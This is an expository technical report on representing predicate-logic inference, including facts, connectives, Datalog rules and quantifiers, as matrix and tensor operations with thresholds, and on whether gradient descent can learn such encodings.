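# Symbolic logical reasoning as learned linear transformations

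## The question and the ideas it uses

Predicate logic is the part of logic that deals with objects, their properties and the relations between them. A program that reasons in predicate logic stores statements as strings of symbols and derives new statements by applying rules. A neural network instead multiplies lists of numbers by tables of numbers, called matrices, and a training procedure called gradient descent adjusts the matrices until the outputs fit a set of examples. This report is about the claim that one can write inference in the style of predicate logic as operations on matrices, and that gradient descent can find those matrices.

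*Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) sets out a general theory for mapping predicate-logic inference to operations on arrays of numbers. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, calls the algebra of neural networks and logic programming "fundamentally equivalent". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not achieve the systematic character of thought. More narrowly, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, question whether the usual way of training networks yields deduction that is correct on every input.

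### Facts, rules and valid inference

In a family of three, Alice is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Charlie. These two facts are written in logical notation as Parent(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Charlie). A fact is a statement that a relation holds of named objects. The order of the names matters, since Parent(Charlie, Bob) would mean that Charlie is Bob's parent. Parent is a two-place predicate because it takes two names, while a property such as being tall takes only one.

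A rule is a statement of which facts follow from which others. Domingos uses a pair of rules that define ancestors:

Ancestor(x, y) ← Parent(x, y)

Ancestor(x, z) ← Ancestor(x, y), Parent(y, z)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The variables x, y and z can each stand for anyone, but each must stand for the same person throughout a rule. From the two facts, the first rule yields Ancestor(Alice, Bob) and Ancestor(Bob, Charlie). Substituting Alice for x, Bob for y and Charlie for z in the second rule then yields Ancestor(Alice, Charlie). Another round adds nothing, so the procedure, known as forward chaining, stops.

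Predicate logic makes the generality of such rules explicit with the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). The second rule holds for all x, y and z. Since y occurs only to the right of the arrow, the rule can also be read with ∃: x is an ancestor of z if there is some y such that x is an ancestor of y and y is a parent of z. Full predicate logic also has "or", "not" and unrestricted nesting of quantifiers. The two ancestor rules are written in Datalog, a small fragment of predicate logic. Basic Datalog has no "not", and its rules cannot conclude that some unnamed object exists. The two rules that Smolensky and colleagues work through in detail have the same simple form, so "predicate logic" in this debate often refers to a more limited logic than logicians mean by the term.

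The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an argument as valid if no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. An interpretation fixes which objects the names stand for and which relations the predicates stand for. The step from the two facts and the two rules to Ancestor(Alice, Charlie) is valid, and it stays valid if Parent means "lies directly north of" and Ancestor means "lies north of". The step from Ancestor(Alice, Charlie) to Parent(Alice, Charlie) is not valid, because in this family Alice is Charlie's ancestor but not Charlie's parent. A deductive procedure is sound if it derives only valid conclusions and complete if it derives all of them.

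### Vectors, matrices and gradient descent

A vector is a list of numbers and a matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives a new vector. Each new entry is a weighted sum of the old entries, with the weights in one row of the matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) turns (1, 4) into (2·1 + 1·4, 0·1 + 3·4) = (6, 12). A one-hot vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying a matrix by it gives one column of the matrix. The same matrix turns (0, 1) into its second column, (1, 3). One-hot vectors can serve as names for the items in a list, such as (1, 0, 0) for Alice, (0, 1, 0) for Bob and (0, 0, 1) for Charlie.

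A function f is a linear map if f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v) and f(cu) = c·f(u) for every number c. Multiplication by a matrix has both properties, and every linear map between lists of numbers is multiplication by some matrix. The layers that engineers call linear usually compute Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is a constant vector.

A multilinear map takes several vectors and is linear in each one while the others stay fixed. With two vectors, it is called bilinear. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) gives the multiplication of two numbers x and y as the simplest example. Doubling x doubles the product, but doubling both x and y quadruples it, so the product is not linear in the pair.

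A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices; a vector has one and a matrix two. A tensor T with three indices holds the numbers of a bilinear map, which combines vectors u and v into a vector w:

w_k = Σ_i Σ_j T_ijk u_i v_j

This is a case of tensor contraction, multiplying tensors and summing over the indices they share. Matrix multiplication, C_ik = Σ_j A_ij B_jk, is a simple case. *The Syntax and Semantics of einsum* (Wenig, Blacher and colleagues, 2025) points out that the order of the matrices matters, since AB and BA generally differ. In the same way, a spouse's parent is not a parent's spouse.

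A threshold is a step function that turns numbers above a cut-off into 1 and the rest into 0. It is not linear because, with the cut-off at 0, it sends both 1 and 1 + 1 to 1, while a linear map that sends 1 to 1 must send 1 + 1 to 2.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes a model's numbers in the direction that most reduces its error. Suppose a model with a single weight w outputs wx, the right output for x = 1 is 2, and the error is ½(w − 2)², whose slope is w − 2. If w starts at 0 and each step subtracts half the slope, w takes the values 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. This procedure fails with a threshold function, because the function's graph is flat on either side of the jump and the slope there is zero. Networks that learn by gradient descent therefore use other functions, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which is a smooth approximation to a threshold. Another is the rectified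 linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

### Why stacked linear maps collapse into one

A deep network passes a vector through many layers in turn. If every layer is linear, the depth adds nothing to what the network can compute. For two layers W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, and W₂W₁ is itself just a matrix. Added constants do not help, as the algebra in Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a textbook chapter, makes plain:

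W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side has the form of a single layer. Repeating the argument shrinks a hundred layers to one.

This is a serious restriction for logic, because a single linear layer cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), even with a threshold. For example, two people are half-siblings if they share exactly one parent. Let m be 1 if they have the same mother and 0 if not, and let f record the same for the father. The output should be the XOR of m and f, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a layer could compute this by outputting 1 whenever am + bf + c > 0 and 0 otherwise. The case with no shared parent requires c ≤ 0, and the two half-sibling cases require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives a + b + 2c > 0, hence a + b + c > −c ≥ 0, so the layer wrongly outputs 1 for full siblings.

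Two linear layers with a ReLU between them succeed, because ReLU(m + f) − 2·ReLU(m + f − 1) gives the right answer in all four cases. For full siblings, it gives 2 − 2 = 0. This is why ordinary networks put a nonlinear function between their layers.

A stack of linear maps can compute only what a single linear map can, but it trains differently. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys a large body of theory about this training. With one weight per layer, the output of two layers is w₂w₁x, and the error in the earlier example becomes ½(w₂w₁ − 2)². Its slope with respect to w₁ is w₂(w₂w₁ − 2), so each weight affects how fast the other learns. At w₁ = w₂ = 0 both slopes are zero, although the error is far from its minimum. When training starts near such a point, the error typically stays nearly flat for long stretches, with sharp drops between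 them. Many pairs of weights also have the same product (1 and 2, or 4 and ½), so even a perfect fit does not determine the individual matrices.

### Three readings of the claim

"Learned linear transformations" can mean at least three things, and the claim is much stronger on some readings than on others.

- Reading (a): a single linear map acts on a fixed encoding of the facts.
- Reading (b): the computation consists of products of learned matrices and tensors, and is therefore multilinear.
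- Reading (c): learned linear maps alternate with fixed nonlinear functions, as in any ordinary neural network.

Smolensky and colleagues supply a rule about location for each of the first two, using matrices and tensors that they derive by hand. Under the persistence rule, whatever is in a place at one moment is still there at the next. Each conclusion depends on a single fact, so the rule can be written as a matrix that acts on the encoded store of facts. Under the transitivity rule, if the apple is with John and John is in the kitchen, the apple is in the kitchen. A linear map cannot produce this conclusion because it depends on two facts together. If the store is the sum u + v of two fact vectors, a linear map f gives f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v), which contains only what each fact would have produced alone. Smolensky and colleagues therefore use a multilinear operation that takes the store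 of facts as input twice. The second ancestor rule also joins two facts, so a linear map cannot implement it either.

Reading (a) is still easy to satisfy if the encoding can be any size. Each of the four combinations of m and f can have its own one-hot vector, in the order neither, father only, mother only, both. The half-sibling test is then a linear map, the matrix with the single row (0, 1, 1, 0). The same method turns every function on a finite list of cases into a linear map, but n yes-or-no inputs need a vector with 2ⁿ entries. The important questions under reading (a) are therefore whether a reasonably small encoding will do and whether it requires someone to have worked out the answers beforehand.

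Under reading (b), multiplication replaces the large encoding. The expression m + f − 2mf equals XOR exactly and is bilinear in the vectors (1, m) and (1, f). Domingos combines readings (b) and (c) by writing a logical rule as a tensor contraction followed by a threshold.

### Any finite logical problem fits in some network

On reading (c), nobody needs to argue about existence for finite problems. A Boolean function takes a fixed number of inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. A Boolean circuit computes such a function by wiring together gates for "and", "or" and "not". Each gate has a short equivalent in a network, as Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, sets out:

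NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The three-person family has nine possible Parent facts, counting absurd ones such as Parent(Bob, Bob), so the network has nine inputs. The input p_AB is the truth value of Parent(Alice, Bob), and the others are named the same way. Alice is an ancestor of Charlie if she is his parent, or if she is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Charlie. The network computes h = ReLU(p_AB + p_BC − 1) and then outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − p_AC − h). With these two ReLU units, it gives the right answer for all 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of Parent facts.

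*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a general recipe that needs no insight into the problem. It assigns one hidden unit to each of the 2^m possible settings of m inputs. The unit adds up the inputs that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and shifts the total so that it equals 1 on an exact match and is 0 or less otherwise. After the ReLU, exactly one unit is active, and the last layer looks up the answer for that setting. For the family, this would take 512 units, although two are enough.

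Translating a circuit gate by gate produces a network about the same size as the circuit. In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2021) use two ReLU layers for each layer of the circuit. The hardest functions on B inputs have no small circuit, and for these *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) gives an upper bound on network size proportional to 2^B.

These constructions are exact only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues note that on inputs that vary continuously, a ReLU network can only approximate the jump of a threshold with a steep ramp, and it gives intermediate values on the ramp. The constructions also require a finite domain. The ancestor rules hold for families of any size, but the network above handles only three people. Bates partly overcomes this limit by compiling Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer,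 into networks that run one step of the machine at a time. One of these networks checks whether brackets balance, for up to 100 steps, and all its weights come from the machine's description, without any training. No such network can decide the validity of every argument in full predicate logic, because a network that runs on a computer is an algorithm, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

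### Three tests

Since it is so easy to show that an encoding exists under reading (c), a result about neural networks and logic means little until we know which of three tests it passes. The first is whether an encoding exists, meaning that some choice of vectors and matrices performs the inference. The second is whether training finds it, starting from arbitrary numbers and using only examples. The third is whether the result holds on new cases, such as people, combinations of facts or lengths of ancestry that were absent from the training data.

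Parity functions show that training can fail to find a function even when a network can represent it. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the inputs in some chosen subset are 1, so XOR is parity on two inputs. Furman and colleagues study networks of multilinear maps arranged in a tree, a clear case of reading (b), and show that these can express every parity function exactly while passing only two numbers along each connection. Yet gradient descent, on the standard theoretical model of it, cannot learn the class of parity functions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is wrong about one member of the subset scores no better than one that is wrong about all of them. The error therefore provides almost no information about how to improve the guess. This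 result rules out any general argument that a network will learn whatever it can represent, but it is a worst-case result about an unknown subset of many inputs and does not imply that a family tree is hard to learn.

A matrix that fits its training examples can likewise fail on new cases. Suppose the half-sibling problem is one-hot encoded and the matrix is trained on three of the four combinations. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The input for the missing combination is always 0, so its weight never changes. Even though the encoding exists and training fits every example perfectly, the answer for the fourth combination stays what it was before training.

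György and colleagues make a more general version of this point. Ordinary training aims for a low average error on inputs like those in the training data, but deduction requires a low error even on the worst input, which a low average does not guarantee. They prove that this problem arises even when the rule is a threshold on a weighted sum of yes-or-no inputs. Unless the learning method and the data suit the task unusually well, a learner needs an extremely large number of examples to learn the rule exactly. They still think learning that is exact on all inputs is possible, and want researchers to design training methods for it.

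## Truth values, connectives and predicates as matrices

*Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (Grefenstette, 2013) gives a complete, hand-written encoding of predicate logic without quantifiers in tensors. In computational linguistics, the paper's field, researchers often represent a word by a vector of counts of the words that appear near it in text. Such vectors are easy to obtain and compare, but they have no counterpart to "not", "if" or valid inference. Grefenstette aimed to show that tensors can supply the missing logic, and left open how to find the right tensors for real words.

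### Objects, predicates and relations

In this encoding, true is the vector (1, 0), false is the vector (0, 1), and objects are one-hot vectors. In a domain of three people, John is (1, 0, 0), Chris is (0, 1, 0) and Tom is (0, 0, 1).

A one-place predicate is a matrix with two rows and a column for each object. Each column holds the predicate's truth value for that object. If John and Chris are mathematicians and Tom is not, the matrix for "is a mathematician" has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying it by Tom's vector gives the third column, (0, 1), which is false.

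Grefenstette's printed calculation for "John is a mathematician" contains a slip, because it multiplies the matrix by (0, 1, 0), which is Chris's vector. With John's vector the calculation is

(1·1 + 1·0 + 0·0, 0·1 + 0·0 + 1·0) = (1, 0)

The answer is "true" either way, since Chris is also a mathematician, and nothing else in the paper depends on the mistake. *Simulating Basic Logic with Tensors*, a runnable code notebook that reproduces the construction, repeats the mistake in a displayed formula but uses the correct vector in the code.

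A two-place relation needs a tensor with three indices, one for the truth value and one for each of the two objects. Grefenstette's example has two people, John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1). Mary loves John and herself, while John loves only himself. One can picture the tensor for "loves" as two square layers, with a row for each person who loves and a column for each person loved:

- The "true" layer has the rows (1, 0) for John and (1, 1) for Mary.
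- The "false" layer has the rows (0, 1) for John and (0, 0) for Mary.

Contracting the tensor with Mary's vector in the first role keeps Mary's row from each layer and gives a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which represents the predicate "is loved by Mary". Multiplying this matrix by John's vector gives (1, 0), so "Mary loves John" is true. Contracting with John's vector first gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying it by Mary's vector gives (0, 1), so "John loves Mary" is false. Both results agree with the paper's.

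With n objects, a two-place relation takes 2n² numbers and a k-place relation takes 2n^k. Half of these numbers are redundant, because each entry in the "false" layer is 1 minus the matching entry in the "true" layer. For a two-place relation, the "true" layer alone is a matrix that represents the relation, called a relation matrix.

### Connectives as truth tables

The matrix for "not" has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It swaps the two entries of a truth vector, so it turns true into false and false into true.

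"And", "or" and "if" each combine two truth values. Grefenstette represents each of them as a tensor with 2 × 2 × 2 entries, printed flat as a matrix with two rows and four columns. The flat matrix acts on the Kronecker product of the two truth vectors, written ⊗, which lists every product of an entry of the first with an entry of the second:

(a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd)

If both statements are definitely true or false, this product is a one-hot vector that names one of the four possible combinations. The four columns of a connective's matrix are therefore the four lines of its truth table:

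| Connective | p and q both true | only p true | only q true | both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| p or q | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| if p then q | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| exclusive or | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

These pieces suffice for a whole sentence, such as "If Mary loves John, then John does not love Mary":

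1. The tensor for "loves" gives (1, 0) for "Mary loves John" and (0, 1) for "John loves Mary".
2. The matrix for "not" turns (0, 1) into (1, 0).
3. The Kronecker product is (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 0).
4. The matrix for "if" turns this into its first column, (1, 0), so the sentence is true.

Without the "not", the product in step 3 would be (1, 0) ⊗ (0, 1) = (0, 1, 0, 0). This selects the second column, (0, 1), so the sentence "If Mary loves John, then John loves Mary" is false.

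The connective matrices are older than Grefenstette's paper. *Vector logic allows counterfactual virtualization by The Square Root of NOT* (Mizraji, 2020) reviews vector logic, a system that Mizraji, a biophysicist, first published in 1992. The truth values in this system can be any two perpendicular vectors of length 1. If true is (1, 1)/√2 and false is (1, −1)/√2, for instance, "not" is the matrix that flips the sign of a vector's second entry.

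Vector logic also turns some laws of logic into equations between matrices. The equivalence of "if p then q" and "not p, or q" becomes L = D(N ⊗ I), where L is the matrix for "if", D for "or", N for "not", and I is the identity matrix. The factor N ⊗ I negates the first statement and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying D by this factor swaps D's first two columns with its last two, which gives the matrix for "if" in the table.

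The encoding evaluates sentences in a situation that someone has already described. Whoever fills in the matrix for "is a mathematician" must know who the mathematicians are. The matrix for "if" gives the truth value of a conditional, but it does not use a conditional and its premise to add the conclusion to a store of facts. The tensors describe a single interpretation, while validity concerns all interpretations. The encoding also lacks quantifiers. *Embedding Tarskian Semantics in Vector Spaces* (Sato, 2017) points out that Grefenstette had to treat them in a separate framework.

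### Truth values that are not certain

The connective matrices also accept a vector such as (0.7, 0.3), for a statement that is true with probability 0.7. Since each column adds up to 1, the two entries of the output add up to 1 as well. Mizraji (2015), in *Differential and Integral Calculus for Logical Operations*, gives the resulting probability of truth for two statements with probabilities a and b:

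- p and q: ab
- p or q: a + b − ab
- if p then q: 1 − a(1 − b)
- exclusive or: a + b − 2ab

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the results are 0.14, 0.76, 0.44 and 0.62. They are correct if the statements are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the other. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) use the same two numbers in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* to stress that the way to combine numbers depends on what they mean, and that multiplying is right for independent events.

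A statement is not independent of itself unless its probability is 0 or 1, so multiplying probabilities can give wrong results when a statement appears twice. If p has probability 0.7, "p and p" should also have probability 0.7, since it means the same as p, but the matrix for "and" gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. For the contradiction "p and not p", it gives 0.21 instead of 0. If p has probability a, Mizraji's formulas give "p if and only if p" the value a² + (1 − a)², which is only ½ when a is ½, although the statement is always true.

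Valid inferences have the same problem. "If p, and if p then q, then q" is true in all four cases, but when p and q each have probability ½, the calculation gives 13/16 instead of 1. The inner "if" comes to ¾, joining it to p with "and" gives ⅜, and the outer "if" gives 1 − ⅜ · ½ = 13/16. Equivalent formulas can also give different results. *Simulating Basic Logic with Tensors* builds "exclusive or" out of other connectives, as "(p or q) and (not p or not q)". For probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, this version gives 0.76 × 0.86 ≈ 0.65, while the matrix for "exclusive or" gives 0.62. The results differ because p and q each occur twice in the longer formula, and the calculation treats every occurrence as an independent statement.

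The error comes from the Kronecker product, which computes the probabilities of the four combinations from only two numbers. Given the true probabilities of the four combinations, the connective matrices return the exact answer, regardless of how the statements depend on each other. For "p and p", these probabilities are (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3), and the matrix for "and" correctly turns them into (0.7, 0.3).

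The same repair works for any number of statements. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) calls each combination of truth values a world. The probability of a formula is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. This sum is linear in the world probabilities. But n statements have 2ⁿ world probabilities, whereas a model that assumes independence needs only n probabilities.

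Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate what the shortcut loses with a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. If each lamp is on half the time, multiplying their probabilities gives a ¼ chance that both are on. A model that treats the lamps as independent can bring this probability down to 0 only by being certain that the red lamp is off or that the green lamp is off. They prove a general version of this result and conclude that training such a model to satisfy a logical constraint pushes it towards overconfidence.

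Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the training objective instead, because it left out examples that violate the constraint. When they included such examples, they saw no overconfidence in a version of the task where images of the digits 0 and 1 represent lamps that are off and on. But in this version each image determines whether its lamp is on, so once the images are given, no dependence between the lamps remains to be modeled. The experiment is evidence about training, but it does not show that n separate probabilities can describe the uncertain traffic light.

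Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice. A system can start from independent basic events and use rules to derive statements that depend on each other through shared causes. The resulting probabilities are correct if the system tracks which basic events each statement depends on, but calculating them exactly can require a great deal of computation. In general, the calculation is at least as hard as counting all the worlds in which an arbitrary formula is true.

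### Why truth values side by side are not enough

The connectives are linear here only because the encoding first multiplies the truth vectors together. Suppose instead that two truth values x and y, each 0 or 1, stand side by side in the vector (x, y). A linear map plus a constant then has the form f(x, y) = ax + by + c, and it always satisfies

f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) = a + b + 2c = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

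"And" would require 1 + 0 = 0 + 0, and "exclusive or" would require 0 + 0 = 1 + 1. "Or" and "if" fail too. Only six of the sixteen possible connectives on two inputs satisfy the equation, and none of them depends on both inputs. The six are always true, always false, x, y, not x, and not y.

Longer vectors do not help if x and y are still encoded separately. Suppose x and y each have an embedding with a thousand entries, and the input is one embedding followed by the other. A matrix acts on each part separately and adds the results, so its output has the form g(x) + h(y), which satisfies the same equation. A matrix can compute a connective that depends on both inputs only if the encoding has at least one entry that depends on x and y jointly, such as the product xy.

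With a threshold on its output, a linear map can compute "and", since x + y exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. It still cannot compute "exclusive or", as the half-sibling example showed.

A linear map with a threshold can compute every function of two inputs except "exclusive or" and its negation. The share of functions it can compute falls quickly as inputs are added. It can compute 104 of the 256 functions of three inputs, 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four, and only about one in 45,000 of the functions of five.

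### What exact linearity costs

Multiplying all the truth vectors together removes this limit. *Observability of Boolean Networks via Set Controllability Approach* (2018), a control theory paper, includes the theorem that for every Boolean function of n inputs, exactly one matrix with a single 1 in each column and zeros elsewhere computes the function from the product of the n truth vectors. The matrix has two rows and 2ⁿ columns. A family of ten has 100 possible Parent facts, so the matrix would need 2¹⁰⁰ columns, or about 10³⁰.

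An encoding of n binary inputs needs at least 2ⁿ entries if every function of the inputs has to be linear on it. A linear map with one output computes a weighted sum of the encoding's entries. For each of the 2ⁿ input combinations, there is a function that is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others, and none of these functions is a weighted sum of the rest. Weighted sums of fewer than 2ⁿ entries therefore cannot produce them all.

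The encoding can be much smaller if only functions of two statements at a time need to be linear. Any function of two truth values x and y can be written as c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃xy for suitable constants. An encoding that contains the number 1, each truth value, and the product of each pair therefore makes every such function linear. For 100 statements, it has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 entries.

The exponential construction also works outside logic. *Cooperative Control via Congestion Game Approach* (2017) has a version of the theorem for inputs with any finite number of values. As with the one-hot half-sibling test, the matrix stores the output for each possible input in a separate column. It could just as well store a fallacy, such as inferring p from q and "if p then q", or a table of random answers.

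The existence of a linear encoding therefore shows little, even if the encoding is small, because a single-entry encoding works if that entry is already the answer. A substantive claim must also include what it takes to compute the encoding and whether the same numbers work for many different cases.

The two halves of Grefenstette's construction differ sharply by that last standard. The tensor for "and" has the same eight entries whatever statements it joins. Joining 100 statements pair by pair takes 99 uses of this tensor, whereas a single linear map on the product of all the truth vectors would need 2¹⁰⁰ columns. The tensor also gives the right result for statements that nobody had in mind when choosing its entries. The pairwise calculation is multilinear, and it is exact as long as every truth value is definite.

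The predicates, in contrast, are lookup tables. John's column in the matrix for "is a mathematician" does not constrain Tom's, and a fourth person needs a fourth column. A binary relation among 1,000 people has two million entries in this encoding, and someone has to supply every independent entry. Gradient descent would not fill in a column whose one-hot input never occurs in training.

Word vectors derived from text do overlap, so what holds for "car" can carry over to "automobile". But Grefenstette concedes that such vectors "do not cleanly represent elements of a logical domain". The paper proposes either inferring a logical domain from the similarities between word vectors or learning higher-dimensional versions of the logical tensors, but leaves both to future work.

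## Applying rules and quantifiers by matrix multiplication

The tensors for "and" and "if" evaluate statements about particular people. A rule with variables applies to every choice of people at once and adds new facts to the store. Applying the rule consists mostly of matrix multiplication, plus a threshold.

### A rule as a contraction and a threshold

Domingos observes that a Datalog rule is a tensor contraction followed by a threshold, and illustrates this with the rule

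Aunt(x, z) ← Sister(x, y), Parent(y, z)

Let S, P and A be the relation matrices for Sister, Parent and Aunt. The rule then becomes

A_xz = H(Σ_y S_xy P_yz)

where H(t) is 1 if t is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. The product S_xy P_yz is 1 only if x is a sister of y and y is a parent of z, so multiplication plays the part of "and". The sum over y is an ordinary matrix product, so the whole formula is A = H(SP).

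Suppose Bob and Cara have a son, Dan, and Bob also has a daughter, Eve, from an earlier relationship. Ann is Bob's half-sister through her mother and Cara's half-sister through her father, and Fay is Cara's full sister. If half-sisters count as sisters, the relevant part of S, with columns for Bob and Cara, has the rows (1, 1) for Ann and (0, 1) for Fay. The relevant part of P, with columns for Dan and Eve, has the rows (1, 1) for Bob and (1, 0) for Cara. The product has four entries:

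- Ann and Dan: 1·1 + 1·1 = 2
- Ann and Eve: 1·1 + 1·0 = 1
- Fay and Dan: 0·1 + 1·1 = 1
- Fay and Eve: 0·1 + 1·0 = 0

Ann is Dan's aunt through both Bob and Cara, so their entry is 2. The threshold turns the 2 into 1 and leaves the other entries unchanged, giving the matrix for Aunt the rows (1, 1) for Ann and (1, 0) for Fay. Without the threshold, the entries would be counts of derivations instead of truth values. Applying "not" to the 2 would then give 1 − 2 = −1, which is not a truth value.

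The same method handles predicates with more places by adding indices. The rule Owns(z, y) ← Gives(x, y, z), meaning that whoever receives a thing owns it, becomes O_zy = H(Σ_x G_xyz). The sum runs only over variables that are missing from the left of the arrow. In Daughter(x, z) ← Parent(z, x), Female(x), both variables appear on the left, so D_xz = P_zx F_x needs no sum or threshold. When two rules have the same conclusion, adding their results before applying H combines them with a logical "or".

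The relation matrices are still lookup tables, but the rule itself has no entries to fill in, and its formula, H(SP), is the same however many people there are. Domingos also runs such rules on compressed vectors instead of one-hot ones, which occasionally causes errors.

### The threshold as "for some"

In the aunt rule, as in the second ancestor rule, y appears only to the right of the arrow, so it means "for some y". The sum counts the people who satisfy the conditions on y, and the threshold tests whether there is at least one, so it acts as the quantifier ∃ in this encoding.

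In the paper on Tarskian semantics, Sato extends the idea to every formula of predicate logic over a finite domain, including those with nested quantifiers. Sato replaces H with min(t, 1), which gives the same result when t is a non-negative integer. Sato treats "for all" as "there is no exception", so the value of "for all z, F" is 1 minus the value of "for some z, not F".

For example, "each of the two children has an aunt" contains both quantifiers, ∀z ∃x Aunt(x, z). One can evaluate it from the inside out:

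1. Adding up the columns of the matrix for Aunt gives 2 for Dan and 1 for Eve.
2. The cap turns these into 1 and 1, so each child has an aunt.
3. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0 and 0, so neither child is an exception.
4. The exceptions add up to 0, and 1 − 0 = 1, so the sentence is true.

Sato gives the quantifier its own tensor, with one index for each place where the variable occurs. An entry is 1 if all its indices are equal and 0 otherwise. For a variable that occurs twice, as y does in the aunt rule, the tensor is the identity matrix, so it disappears from the product SP. The quantifier is therefore multilinear except for the cap.

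The same tools can test whether a rule holds in a given set of facts. Suppose the family's records list Ann and Fay as aunts of Dan but omit that Ann is Eve's aunt. Multiplying each entry of H(SP) by 1 minus the corresponding recorded entry and adding the results gives 1, the number of pairs that violate the rule. Forward chaining would instead use the rule to add the missing fact.

### Why Grefenstette's quantifiers are not multilinear

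Grefenstette also found that quantifiers need a nonlinear step in an encoding that represents sets as vectors. Each vector has one entry per object, which is 1 if the object belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. In a domain of two dogs and a cat, the set of dogs is (1, 1, 0). If the second dog and the cat are brown, "brown" is a matrix with 0, 1, 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 1, 0), the set of brown dogs.

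Two functions then handle the quantifiers. "exists" returns true if its vector has a non-zero entry, and "forall" takes two sets and returns true if the first is a subset of the second. In the example, "there is a brown dog" is true and "all dogs are brown" is false.

Grefenstette's proof that neither function is multilinear relies on the empty set, whose vector contains only zeros. Doubling this vector leaves it unchanged, so "exists" must still return false, which is the vector (0, 1). A linear map would have to return twice that, (0, 2), so "exists" is not linear. The argument for "forall" is similar. All members of the empty set belong to the empty set, so the answer is true, which is (1, 0), but a bilinear map would have to return (2, 0) when either input is doubled.

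The function for "exists" is not linear even if true is written as 1 and false as 0. The earlier argument does not cover this encoding, because a linear map can send the zero vector to the number 0. But the function must return 1 for the set that contains only the first dog and 1 for the set that contains only the second, so a linear map would return 2 instead of 1 for the set of both. The threshold removed the same excess from the entry for Ann and Dan.

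The proof does not cover much larger encodings. If each possible set had its own one-hot vector, like each case in the half-sibling test, "exists" would be linear. But the vectors would need eight entries for three animals and 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion, for 30 objects.

Nor does the proof rule out a multilinear function of many separate inputs. If x₁ to x_n are the entries of the set's vector, then

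exists = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)···(1 − x_n)

is correct whenever each entry is 0 or 1. It is multilinear in the n vectors (1, x₁) to (1, x_n), though not in the single vector (x₁, ..., x_n). For Ann and Dan it gives 1 − (1 − 1)(1 − 1) = 1 without a threshold. The price is a product whose length grows with the number of objects. Grefenstette's result is thus about one compact way of writing sets, and the threshold is a cheap way to avoid a large encoding or a long product.

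### Repeating a rule until nothing changes

The ancestor rules use their own conclusions as premises, so applying them once is not enough. Let A start as the parent matrix P, since every parent is an ancestor. Each round then computes

new A = H(A + AP)

The product AP extends every known line of descent by one generation, and adding A keeps the facts already found.

Suppose Alice is a parent of Bob, Bob of Charlie, and Charlie of Dana. At the start, A contains these three pairs. The first round adds Alice as an ancestor of Charlie, and Bob as an ancestor of Dana. The second round adds Alice as an ancestor of Dana, which gives the rows (0, 1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The third round changes nothing, so A is a fixed point and the calculation stops. The calculation always stops because entries only change from 0 to 1 and there are finitely many of them.

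In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) ran this calculation on family relations recorded in the Bible, with 1,972 people and 1,727 links from parent to child. It reached a fixed point after 74 rounds and produced 33,945 pairs of ancestor and descendant. They checked that every parent counted as an ancestor, that a further round added nothing, and that nobody was their own ancestor. The experiment confirms that the encoding works at a realistic size. It involved no training, because they took the parent matrix from the records and wrote the rule by hand.

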